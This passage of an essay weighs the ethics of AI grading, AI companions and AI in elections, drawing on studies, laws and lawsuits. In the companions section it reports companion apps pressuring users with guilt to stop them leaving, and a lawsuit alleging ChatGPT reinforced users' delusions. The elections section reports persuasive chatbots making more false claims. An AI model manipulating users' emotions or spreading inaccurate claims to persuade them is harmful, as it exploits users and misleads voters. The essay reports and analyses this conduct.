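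Students could also object that nobody had looked at what they had done, and this would have been true even if the formula had been equally accurate for rich and poor schools. A grade is supposed to certify what a particular student knows, but the formula produced something closer to a forecast based on the student's school. This is a corruption objection, because it concerns the grade's purpose as a certificate, and it doesn't apply to a program that marks the student's own exam script.

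It is hard to tell how much people minded being judged by a formula, because hardly anyone turns down a better grade. Someone who objected on principle should have refused the formula's grade even when it was higher than the teacher's. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual at the time, later told MPs that the mistake had been to think the public would ever accept the scheme. Williamson draws a more cautious lesson, that people react strongly when the government changes the understood terms of an exam, whether by bringing in an algorithm or by letting teachers decide the grades.

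### Is a student owed a reader?

In May 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Ella Stapleton, a business student at Northeastern University in Boston, had found an instruction to ChatGPT in her lecturer's course notes. The syllabus forbade students to use AI without permission. She asked the university to refund her tuition for the course, more than $8,000, and it refused. Her complaint concerned teaching materials rather than grades, and much of it was about the kind of double standard Joseph Sexton had objected to at Vanderbilt.

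The same article described a student at Southern New Hampshire University who received an A for an anthropology essay, then saw that her professor had accidentally posted an exchange asking ChatGPT for feedback to give her. She concluded that the professor hadn't read the essay, though the professor said otherwise. She had no reason to complain about the mark, but she wanted someone to have read her work.

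The objection to AI grading is that students write essays for a reader, and an essay graded by AI may not have one. Delegation itself is not the problem, since many professors have teaching assistants who mark essays for them, and students generally accept this. A teaching assistant reads the essay and can be interested, persuaded or annoyed by it.

Williamson quotes the assessment researchers Bennett and Zhang, who ask how knowing that their audience can't understand or react affects writers. Students may write whatever earns marks. Williamson cites evidence that some automated scoring engines gave undeserved marks to nonsensical essays written in complex language, so a student might learn to sound clever without making sense. Better software might prevent that bad consequence. The intrinsic objection is that even a student who writes as well as before misses out on a reply from someone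 her essay might have persuaded.

Many students don't get such a reply now. A teacher with 150 essays needs 25 hours to spend ten minutes on each. If she has only five hours, each essay gets two minutes, and the student gets a tick and perhaps "good point". Her students are not much better off than those of Smith's professors, although she neglects them because of overwork rather than laziness. A program can comment on every paragraph the same evening, while the student still remembers what she was trying to say. That may be a great improvement for a student who wants to know why her third paragraph is confusing.

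Students' opinion of feedback depends partly on where they think it came from. In *AI or Human? Evaluating Student Feedback Perceptions in Higher Education* (2024), Tanya Nazaretsky and colleagues collected ratings of AI and human feedback from 457 university students. When the students learned which was which, they rated the AI feedback lower and preferred the human feedback more strongly. As with the paintings labelled as AI-made, this could be prejudice or a reasonable response to learning that perhaps nobody had read their work.

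Some critics would say that a program can't answer a student because it doesn't understand her. AcaWriter, a classroom writing tool, tells students that it "does not really understand your writing the way people do". This argument gets weaker as models get better at following an argument and finding the flaw in it. A more lasting reason to want a teacher is that reading the essay can change the teacher. She may see a poem differently, notice that half the class has misunderstood a chapter, or ask the student about her idea the following week. (A program could also tell her about the chapter.)

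The objection therefore has little force against a teacher who lets a program correct the grammar and then writes two sentences of her own about the student's argument, but much more against one who passes on the program's comments without reading the essay. If a program saves a teacher twenty hours, she might spend some of them reading essays, but her school might instead give her another class.

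### What the rules protect

In September 2023, Ofqual told exam boards that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work (Ofqual, 2024). Its reasons are that its regulations require human judgement in marking and that AI could make results unfair through bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Ofqual updated the policy in July 2026, but according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, its regulatory approach "remains the same".

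Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces the requirement for human judgement to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking". Under this definition, using a program as the sole marker would break the rules, but Ofqual could rewrite the definition, so it still needs a reason to keep it. Concerns about bias and accuracy are good reasons, but they would no longer apply if exam boards could show that a program was accurate and unbiased. Williamson says that such evidence is not yet widely available but could be in future.

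Ofqual's leaders have sometimes gone further. Schools Week quotes Jo Saxton, a former chief regulator, as saying that AI "cannot and will not replace humans" and that it was "miles off" being safe enough to mark alone. Concerns about safety justify keeping human markers only until AI is safe enough, so she needed a different reason to rule out ever replacing them.

Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that the current chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. Students can now appeal for a second human review, and he said appeals would be difficult to run if AI had been the primary marker. His concerns resemble those of the insurance patient who wanted reasons for the decision and someone to answer for it. But a human examiner could still hear appeals against marks given by AI.

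Human examiners can't fully explain their own judgements either. Williamson describes Jocelyn Maclure's reply that institutions exist partly to make up for the limits of individual reasoning. Exam boards train examiners, give them a common mark scheme and monitor their marks. Maclure's reply is a good argument against AI marking only when the program lacks similar checks.

The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, comes closer to guaranteeing students a human reader. Its *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) allows teachers to use AI to help mark work that counts towards a qualification, but a person must "review all the work in its entirety", decide the mark and remain responsible for it. This requirement gives up much of the time that AI could save. It may also fail to produce an independent judgement because, as Williamson notes, people often check work less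 well than they would do it themselves. A teacher who sees that the program has given 14 out of 20 may read the essay looking for reasons to agree. If she had to decide her own mark first, the student would have a proper reader and the program could still catch mistakes. Ofqual already favours using AI for this kind of quality assurance.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk, which means schools may use them if they and the developers meet certain conditions. Its stated reasons are that such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and that badly designed ones can discriminate. These reasons concern consequences and fairness, and the Act does not say that students are owed a person to read their work.

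In October 2026, Bauckham used stronger language about students' own use of AI, calling the "outsourcing" of their thinking an "assault" on human potential (Tes, *Ofqual chief warns against 'undiscriminating' AI use in schools*, 2026). A teacher who outsources her reading might deserve some of the same criticism, but England's marking rules, which require a person to mark exam scripts, cover only work that counts towards a qualification. They don't stop a teacher from returning a fourteen-year-old's homework essay unread, with a program's comments on it, although that student has more reason to expect a reply than an exam candidate, who never gets one.

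## AI companions

AI companions are programs that hold personal conversations over months or years, remember what users tell them, and play the part of a friend, partner or confidant. They can talk with a user all night. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI offers many characters, including many invented by other users.

China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) begins with Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old who got angry when someone bumped into her on the subway but did not call a friend or message her boyfriend. Suppose she told an AI companion instead. A critic who says this corrupts friendship might mean that the companion isn't a friend. In that case, Zhao has something other than friendship, as she would with a hired friend, and her real friendships are as good as they were. If the company has wronged her, it has done so by deceiving her into thinking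 she has a friend. But the critic might instead mean that people who get used to a confidant that is always available and never needs anything will start to expect the same of each other, making friendship between people worse.

The first claim depends on what friendship is and what the program is like. The second is a charge of consequentialist corruption, so it needs evidence that companions have changed people's expectations.

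### What a friend has to be

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and that each knows the other does. He says no one can be friends with wine, because wine cannot return affection and a person who wishes it well only hopes it will keep until he drinks it. Some friends value each other mainly for their usefulness, as business partners do, and others for the pleasure of their company. In the best friendships, two good people love each other for their characters. These friendships take a long time to form, but they last because good character lasts.

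AI companions can be useful and pleasant, but Aristotle's definition of friendship also requires goodwill on both sides. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) concludes that a machine could have a chance of perfect friendship with a person only if it were truly virtuous and could wish someone well for their own sake.

The philosopher John Danaher thinks robots could meet even Aristotle's highest standard for friendship. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, he considers four things the best friendships seem to need: shared values and goodwill, honesty about who one is, rough equality, and a wide range of shared activities. Critics say robots can only fake goodwill and honesty. Danaher answers that people can't observe their human friends' feelings directly either. They judge those feelings by what their friends say and do over time, so a robot that behaved the same way for long enough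 would give them the same grounds for trust. He thinks engineers may overcome the technical limits that make robots unequal to humans and narrow the range of shared activities, and he notes that human friends are often unequal too. He also argues that robots that fall short of the ideal could still complement human friendships. For example, Zhao's boyfriend might have a nicer evening if she had already complained about the subway to an AI companion.

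Sven Nyholm, another philosopher of technology, replies in *Humans and Robots* (2020) that people care about what lies behind a friend's behaviour, which is why a hired friend is not a real one. Nyholm adds that we have more evidence about other people than their behaviour, because we know they have brains and bodies like our own.

Danaher's argument shows at most when it is reasonable to believe that one has a friend. British police officers who went undercover in protest groups behaved like friends for years, and the protesters had good reason to trust them. When the protesters found out, they did not conclude that the officers had been their friends because they had behaved convincingly. Nyholm is therefore right that friendship depends on more than behaviour. But nobody has settled whether an AI system could ever care about anyone, so the claim that AI companions are not friends may not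 hold for every future system.

Danaher's own standard also counts against some of the companions people use now. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), analysed 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In about two-fifths of them, the app pressured the user to stay, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly through curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. If a human friend behaved this way, we would have reason to doubt their goodwill.

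*The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) notes that some accounts of friendship do not strictly require reciprocity, so a program's apparent goodwill might be enough even if the user felt none in return. The paper contrasts this with Aristotle's view and mentions philosophers who think that a person who gives nothing back misses a chance to become more grateful or generous. An AI companion never needs a lift to the hospital, which spares the user some trouble but also means that she never does for it much of what friends do for each other.

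### Delusion and make-believe

Robert Sparrow made the argument from deception in a 2002 paper about robot pets for older people. He argued that a robot dog can make its owner much happier only if she mistakes it for something that cares about her. Sparrow thinks people have a duty to see the world as it is, so a company that sells her this delusion does wrong even if she enjoys it.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle had a similar worry when she watched a woman in a nursing home confide in Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal. The woman seemed comforted, but Turkle thought she was really alone, because the seal understood nothing she told it. In *Alone Together* (2011), Turkle argues that people are settling for the performance of a relationship.

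The woman may have known what Paro was. People can grow attached to machines without making any such mistake. In a post for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, Danaher mentions people who have formed strong attachments to lifelike dolls and to a military robot called the MARCbot. In a thesis on friendship with robots, Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend, whom she calls delusional, from users who only imagine it in a game of make-believe. She sees different ethical concerns in each case.

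Hornsby's distinction exposes a gap in Sparrow's argument, since a reader can cry over a character in a novel without thinking that the character exists. If a user knows that her companion is a program and enjoys pretending otherwise, nobody has deceived her. A critic can still say that the companion is not her friend, but she could agree. The remaining objections concern how the companion affects the rest of her life or other people's lives.

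### What the trials measured

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube did. In a week-long study, participants also felt less lonely after their daily chats. Turkle could accept these findings, since she never denied that the woman felt better.

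Turkle also feared that people who accept a robot because it is better than nothing will come to prefer it to people, who are more demanding. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, came closer to testing this by measuring how much participants socialised with family and friends. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining one mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

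After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so both changes might have had another cause, such as the time of year. People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to chat, and people who are becoming isolated may chat more. Comparing the randomly assigned groups was a better test of cause and effect, but the results were inconclusive. People with the engaging voice tended to socialise a little more than those who used text, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The average participant chatted for only 5.3 minutes a day, and 71.5 percent had never used a companion app, so the trial is weak evidence about people who spend their evenings with one.

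*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who talked to Replika every day for three weeks with others who played word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. The lack of an overall effect counts against the idea that companions quickly damage most people's relationships, although such a small, short trial could have missed a modest or slow effect.

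*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, when 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person. The effect was small, with each standard deviation of more intensive use associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being.

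The researchers say this is consistent with AI companions displacing human contact. But they measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they cannot show that it had fallen. Someone might have turned to Character.AI because their friends had moved away.

Even proof that AI companions reduce time spent with friends would not show that users come to think friends should be more convenient, which is what the critic fears. Someone who takes a job in a remote place also sees less of his friends, without changing what he expects of them. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports the closest thing to evidence about attitudes, a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which more than 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. That is worrying, but a single survey can't show whether AI changed their minds,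 and some shy teenagers might have said much the same about video games.

In a proper test, researchers would give some people an AI companion for a year, then ask them and their friends about the ordinary demands of friendship. For example, they could ask whether the person would sit with a friend who was ill and dull company, and whether the person sees it as a fault when a friend disagrees or is slow to reply. None of these studies included such questions, so it is still unknown whether companions change what people expect of friends.

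### Who gets the machine

Suppose a council pays for a carer to visit an old man three times a week, then cuts the visits to one and gives him an AI companion. His neighbour, who has savings, hires someone to visit every day. The old man can complain that this is unfair, whether or not he thinks the companion is a friend.

In a 2006 paper on robots in aged care, Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that care homes would buy robots mainly to save money, and that residents would lose some of the little human contact they had. Their prediction is as much about budgets as about robots, since a council can also cut visits without providing a replacement.

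AI companions do not always replace people. Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun, talks to a smart speaker that her daughter gave her. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) describes how the daughter also taught her to use the AI assistant on her phone. If the daughter still visits as often as before, Chen has lost nothing. The old man, however, has lost two visits a week. Telling him that a companion is better than nothing would not answer his complaint, because the council created the gap that the companion fills.

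The risks may also be unevenly distributed. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that companions can help isolated people, but that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, particularly for people with little support from others. The people with the most reason to try a companion may therefore be the most likely to be harmed by it.

More money for visits would answer the old man's complaint. A rule that gave his neighbour an AI companion instead of a carer would answer only the part about fairness.

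Users also have little power over what the company does with their companion. In February 2023, Replika's developer removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users said their companions had become cold or no longer seemed like the same person, and some grieved. The developer restored the feature for existing users the following month. In December 2024, the maker of Moxie, an $800 robot companion for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) is named after the power companies have in such cases.

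A company can change an AI companion's personality because of a lawsuit or a fall in revenue. Human friends also change and leave, but they make that decision themselves, and the person they leave can ask them why. If Aristotle was right that the best friendships last because character lasts, the company's control is another reason to doubt that companions can provide them. That control also raises a concern about unequal power. A law could address much of this concern without settling what friendship is, for example by requiring companies to give notice of changes or to keep old versions running for users who want them.

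### The reasons behind the rules

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to say that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it human. They must also have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 243* (2025), describes its purpose as addressing the risk of emotional manipulation, particularly in conversations about self-harm.

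The bill defines a companion as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Anyone who thinks only people can meet those needs would have to reject this definition. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) instead defines a companion as a system designed to "simulate" a human or human-like relationship. The two laws impose similar duties, so the difference in wording matters little in practice. New York's law also requires a regular notice that the user is not communicating with a human. A separate New York State Assembly bill, *A. 6767* (2025), would have added to the notice that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". That would have put the state on Nyholm's side of a philosophical dispute, and the notice would have become false if a companion ever did feel something.

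New York went further on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that applies to users under 18. The law lists a dozen "unsafe" features and takes effect on January 1 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companions may not build emotional dependency in minors or pretend to be human, and that companies face penalties of up to $25,000. Companions also may not pretend to be a friend, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026).

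This part of the law seems to assume that AI companions are not friends, since a program can only pretend to be a friend if it isn't one. But its stated ground is safety. The bill concerns features "considered unsafe for minors", and *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Hochul as saying that there had been "too many tragic incidents". If legislators had mainly been concerned about false friendship, they would have had the same reason to protect lonely adults. California also focused on children in September 2026, when it passed bills that included limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

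Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. When it announced the change, the company mentioned regulators' questions about how such chats might affect teenagers even if its content filters worked perfectly. Those effects could include damage to teenagers' friendships. The restriction did not apply to adults.

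Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, under consumer protection law. They allege that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced their delusions and gave them dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend", but only after listing bad advice, violence and suicide. The states' case would have been much weaker if ChatGPT had given users only sound advice, however many people thought of it as a friend.

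China's rules, in force since July 15, 2026, are the only ones discussed here that expressly protect human relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not pander to users or make them dependent in ways that damage their real relationships, or design services to replace real social interaction. Companies must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and give notice before closing a service. They may not offer minors virtual partners or family members.

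Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compared a draft of these rules with American laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). She argues that the American laws let users decide how close they want to be to a machine and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and their relationships as part of a wider social order. New York's new law does not fit her description of American laws, at least for minors. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview with Legal Affairs Reference, Xin calls bonds with chatbots "pseudo-intimacy" that lacks the conflict and friction of real relationships. That is close to a corruption objection, but the risks she lists are loss of privacy, manipulation and addiction, and extreme emotions. She also notes that the rules encourage companies to develop companions for the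 elderly, the group for whom the Sparrows expected machines to replace people.

An AI companion can damage a user's relationships without degrading friendship itself. A man who stops seeing his friends because he can't put his phone down has suffered an ordinary harm, as he would from gambling. China's ban on designing companions to replace social interaction comes closer to the corruption objection, because it could apply even to users who were healthy and content. Suppose a company offered adults a companion that always admitted to being a program, handled talk of suicide well and let people leave when they said goodbye. It would comply with the main duties in New York's law and California's 2025 law, even if most of its users ended up with no other friends. It might break China's ban, but a regulator would have to show that the company had designed it to replace people, and the company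 could reply that it had only meant to provide companionship.

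## AI in elections

An AI companion mostly affects its user, but a chatbot that advises someone how to vote also affects everyone else who lives under the result. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Americans who sought such advice before the November midterms. Whether anything is wrong with this depends on what elections are for. If they exist to add up what people want, a program that tells a voter which candidate would serve her interests makes the total more accurate. If voting is a way of taking part in governing, she ought to do some of the judging herself. Sandel used this contrast in his Oxford lectures to explain why people are not allowed to sell their votes.

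### Selling a vote and voting for a tax cut

His main legal example was the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982). Carl Brown ran for county commissioner in Kentucky in 1979, and he and his running mate promised at a televised press conference to cut their own salaries. They withdrew the promise days later, after learning that it might break a state law against buying votes. Brown won by 10,151 votes, but a Kentucky appeals court ruled that there should be a new election. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Brennan wrote that no democracy "entrusts the selection of leaders to a process of auction or barter", but he thought personal benefit was a reputable reason for voting as long as it came through the normal processes of government.

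Sandel asks why it is disreputable to sell a vote to a party boss for $500 but respectable to cast it for a $500 tax cut. He rejects three possible answers. The first is that the tax cut comes from public funds, which he thinks makes it worse, since a bribe at least costs taxpayers nothing. The second is that politicians break promises, but that only lowers the value of the offer, so a $500 promise with a 50 percent chance of being kept is worth $250. The third is that promises are public, while bribes are secret and go only to some people, but an open market in votes would also be public, and anyone could sell.

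Sandel concludes that all these answers fail because they assume that democracy exists to add up people's interests. If it does, citizens are consumers, and there is no good reason to stop them from selling their votes. The ban makes sense if a vote is a share in self-government. In The Washington Post's *Yes, Vote-Buying Is Illegal. But Why?* (2021), the legal scholar Pamela Karlan sums up the law as allowing candidates to buy votes wholesale but not retail. Sandel is also uneasy about buying votes wholesale.

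His argument is too hasty, because when votes are sold, the result can stop reflecting voters' interests. Suppose a factory wants permission to pollute a town of 10,001 voters, which would cost each of them $1,000. A resident's vote will almost certainly not decide the matter, so she loses very little by selling it for $20. The factory can buy a majority for about $100,000 and do $10 million of damage. A promised tax cut doesn't have this effect, because whether a voter gets the money depends on whether the policy wins, not on how she voted. The Court made a similar point about Brown, whose offer depended on the majority's vote and would have benefited all taxpayers.

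This explains why someone who thinks elections should add up people's interests can oppose most vote sales, but not all. Suppose a woman doesn't care who wins and sells her vote to a neighbour who cares a great deal. The result may reflect people's interests better than it would have without the sale. Only someone who thinks of the vote as a share in self-rule has a reason to object to this sale in itself.

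Satz's rival explanation is that the rich would buy up political power, which is a good reason for the ban in any actual country. But many people would still think the woman was wrong to sell her vote even if everyone in her society had the same wealth. They might fear that a market in votes would soon create new inequalities of power, so the example doesn't prove Sandel right.

### How persuasive chatbots are

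Both views of democracy allow persuasion, since campaigns consist of it. In one of two large studies published in December 2025, Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these chats raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) adds that likely Trump voters shifted by 3.9 points after talking to the model that supported Harris, while likely Harris voters shifted by only 1.51 points after talking to the one that supported Trump. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments in Canada, with 1,530 people, and in Poland, with 2,118, where opposition voters shifted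 by about 10 points. The models' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the models made more false claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual shifted opinions by less than half a point more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. But 29.7 percent of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to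 have persuaded people, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. Models seem to persuade people by making more claims, and to make more mistakes when they do.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues in advance. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, and found that the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

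All these participants had agreed to a political conversation, but most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, the assistant was instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, these voters' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had a single open argument with a chatbot. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, a difference that could easily be chance, and the open argument by 21. Basic income never came up in conversation for 40 percent of the voters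 whose assistant had these instructions.

This is the best evidence so far that a company could not easily change its users' politics in secret, though it covers only one issue. It is less reassuring about campaigns, which can start conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of midterm campaigns used AI programs to text voters, record what they cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate, Ace Parsi of West Virginia, said he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening to them. A voter might reasonably doubt that anyone was listening if she learned that nobody on his staff had read her messages.

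### If every party had the same persuader

Under the equal access test, every party has the same system and can reach the same voters. No party then has more influence than another because of its technology, but the supplier may still have too much influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their 2026 study that companies that build these systems can decide which positions the systems will argue for, even when all users have equal access. A rule that suppliers must serve every lawful party on the same terms would help, but it would not be enough if the same model made more mistakes when it argued for one side, as happened in the experiments by Lin and colleagues.

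If the supplier were also neutral, someone who wants elections to add up voters' interests would worry mainly about accuracy, since a misinformed voter may choose against her own interests. Someone who sees voting as self-rule would find it harder to justify a restriction, because citizens who change their minds on hearing new facts are doing what good citizens should. Vargiu and Nai find it hopeful that polite, factual argument worked so well.

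But participants in the 2026 study could hardly tell which of the AI's claims were true. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and the share that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had lied. People who are swayed by the number of claims, without being able to tell which are true, are not exercising much judgement. This corruption objection would remain even if every party had the same persuader. It also applies to human persuaders, since human debaters who made more claims were more persuasive too. Making the AI write as slowly as a person would remove much of its advantage in each conversation, but a campaign could still hold a million conversations at once.

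*Brown v. Hartlage* suggests a further objection, which is that opponents can't correct mistakes a campaign's chatbot makes in private conversations with voters. The Court was reassured that Brown had made his promise openly, where his opponent could criticise it, and it expected opponents to correct each other's mistakes. A canvasser also speaks to voters in private, but a chatbot can reach far more than the few dozen people she speaks to in a day. Campaigns could answer this objection by letting rivals and journalists question their chatbots and by publishing the chatbots' instructions.

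### Faked recordings

Midterm advertisers had also spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads by October 11, according to a Wesleyan Media Project count cited in Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns and their allies ran more than 80 percent of the ads, and that AI allowed them to show opponents beside unpopular Democrats. Democrats nevertheless won both houses of Congress. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents faked most often, won his Senate race in Texas. He might have won by more without the fakes, so his victory doesn't show that they had no effect.

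Some fakes are wrong on any view of democracy. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. The calls could distort the count and deprive people of their share in governing, though a good impressionist could have done the same damage without AI.

A harder case is an October 2025 ad in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee showed an AI-generated Chuck Schumer saying "Every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. Schumer had said this to a news outlet, but not on camera. If all that matters is whether viewers learned something false about his position, the main complaint is that the ad left out the context. Someone who thinks citizens should judge their leaders for themselves can also object to the invented face and tone of voice, because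 people judge politicians partly by how they say things. An actor reading the quotation over a photograph would have conveyed Schumer's words without inventing how he said them.

Giving every party equal access to AI does not prevent fake recordings from harming elections. If every party fakes recordings of its opponents, none may gain an advantage, but voters can no longer trust any recording, and a politician caught on a genuine one can call it a fake.

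### Letters and votes by machine

Officials also learn what people want from letters and public comments. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. The legislators' response rate was less than two percentage points lower for GPT-3's emails than for the students'.

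If letters matter because officials count them, the danger is that one person can pose as thousands. This was possible without a language model in 2017, when American regulators asked for comments on internet rules and a single college student used simple software to submit more than 7 million under invented names. Checking that each comment comes from a real person would solve this problem. It would not satisfy someone who thinks citizens should take part in the argument, since a real person can send a letter she has not read, just as she can send a preprinted postcard. A program that asks a shopkeeper how a new parking rule would affect her, and then writes down her answer clearly, helps whichever view one holds.

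The physicist César Hidalgo proposed in 2018 that software agents could eventually vote on laws for each citizen. He and two colleagues later used language models to predict which policies individual Brazilians would support. The predictions were more accurate than assuming that people agreed with everything their preferred candidate proposed. Adding the predictions to a survey sample gave a more accurate estimate of what all the participants wanted.

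If elections are meant to add up preferences, a program that predicted them accurately enough would do this better than an election in which many people don't vote. But if elections are meant to let citizens take part in choosing their government, even a perfect program would fail, because a citizen would get the government she would have chosen without helping to choose it. She would lose that role even though no money changed hands, so part of Sandel's objection to selling votes also applies to giving them away.

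Citizens already leave most decisions to representatives, but they choose those representatives and can vote them out, and the representatives have to defend their decisions in public. Software that also deliberates for people raises a further problem, because deliberating requires being open to revising a position, and the software may then vote for something because of arguments that the citizen has never heard and might reject.

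Letting AI advise voters is easier to defend than letting it vote for them, because people have long followed the recommendations of parties, unions and newspapers. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots gave wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates. Wrong facts are bad on any view, and a recommendation may discourage a voter from thinking further. But a voter who would have left a local judgeship blank, and instead uses a chatbot to compare the seven candidates, takes a larger part in self-government.

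### Programs that help people deliberate

The best evidence that AI can improve democracy comes from programs that help people argue with one another. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one such program, the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The program drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, then revised them after members ranked and criticised the drafts. In experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers found that the successful statements gave weight to dissenting views as well as the majority's.

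A program that changes people's preferences might worry someone who values elections only for adding up those preferences, but someone who values self-rule might welcome it. However, the participants wrote to the program and not to each other. If citizens are supposed to learn to listen to people they disagree with, the participants may have done less of that listening themselves because they used the program.

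*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant in online conversations between pairs of people about a divisive issue. The assistant suggested ways for one person to phrase messages, which that person could accept, change or ignore. The other person found the conversation better, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak. Neither changed their position on the issue, so the improvement didn't come from persuasion.

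Later projects have tried to bring AI into party politics. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* describes instructions that turn an ordinary chatbot into a guide to the candidates, and warns that the guide can confidently state falsehoods and be politically biased. Whoever writes the instructions or drafts the group's statement has power over what people discuss. Letting participants reject a draft limits that power, but they can't easily object when the program leaves out an idea.

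### What election rules are trying to protect

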